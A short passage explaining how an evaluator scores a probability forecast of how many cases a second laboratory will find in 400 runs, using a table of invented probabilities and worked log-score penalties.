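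The evaluator forecasts the results by assigning a probability to each range of outcomes. The ranges allow for chance variation in both sets of runs and for a shift of about one percentage point between laboratories, a figure based on judgement.

| Cases in the second laboratory's 400 runs | Forecast probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 13% |
| 8 to 15 | 43% |
| 16 to 23 | 29% |
| 24 to 39 | 14% |
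| 40 or more | 1% |

If the second laboratory finds 19 cases, the evaluator's penalty is −ln 0.29, or 1.24, compared with 1.61 for a forecaster who knew nothing and gave each range 20%. If it finds 45 cases, the evaluator's penalty rises to 4.61. A single penalty that large could be bad luck, but it would still be worth comparing the two laboratories' transcripts to see what the first test had missed.
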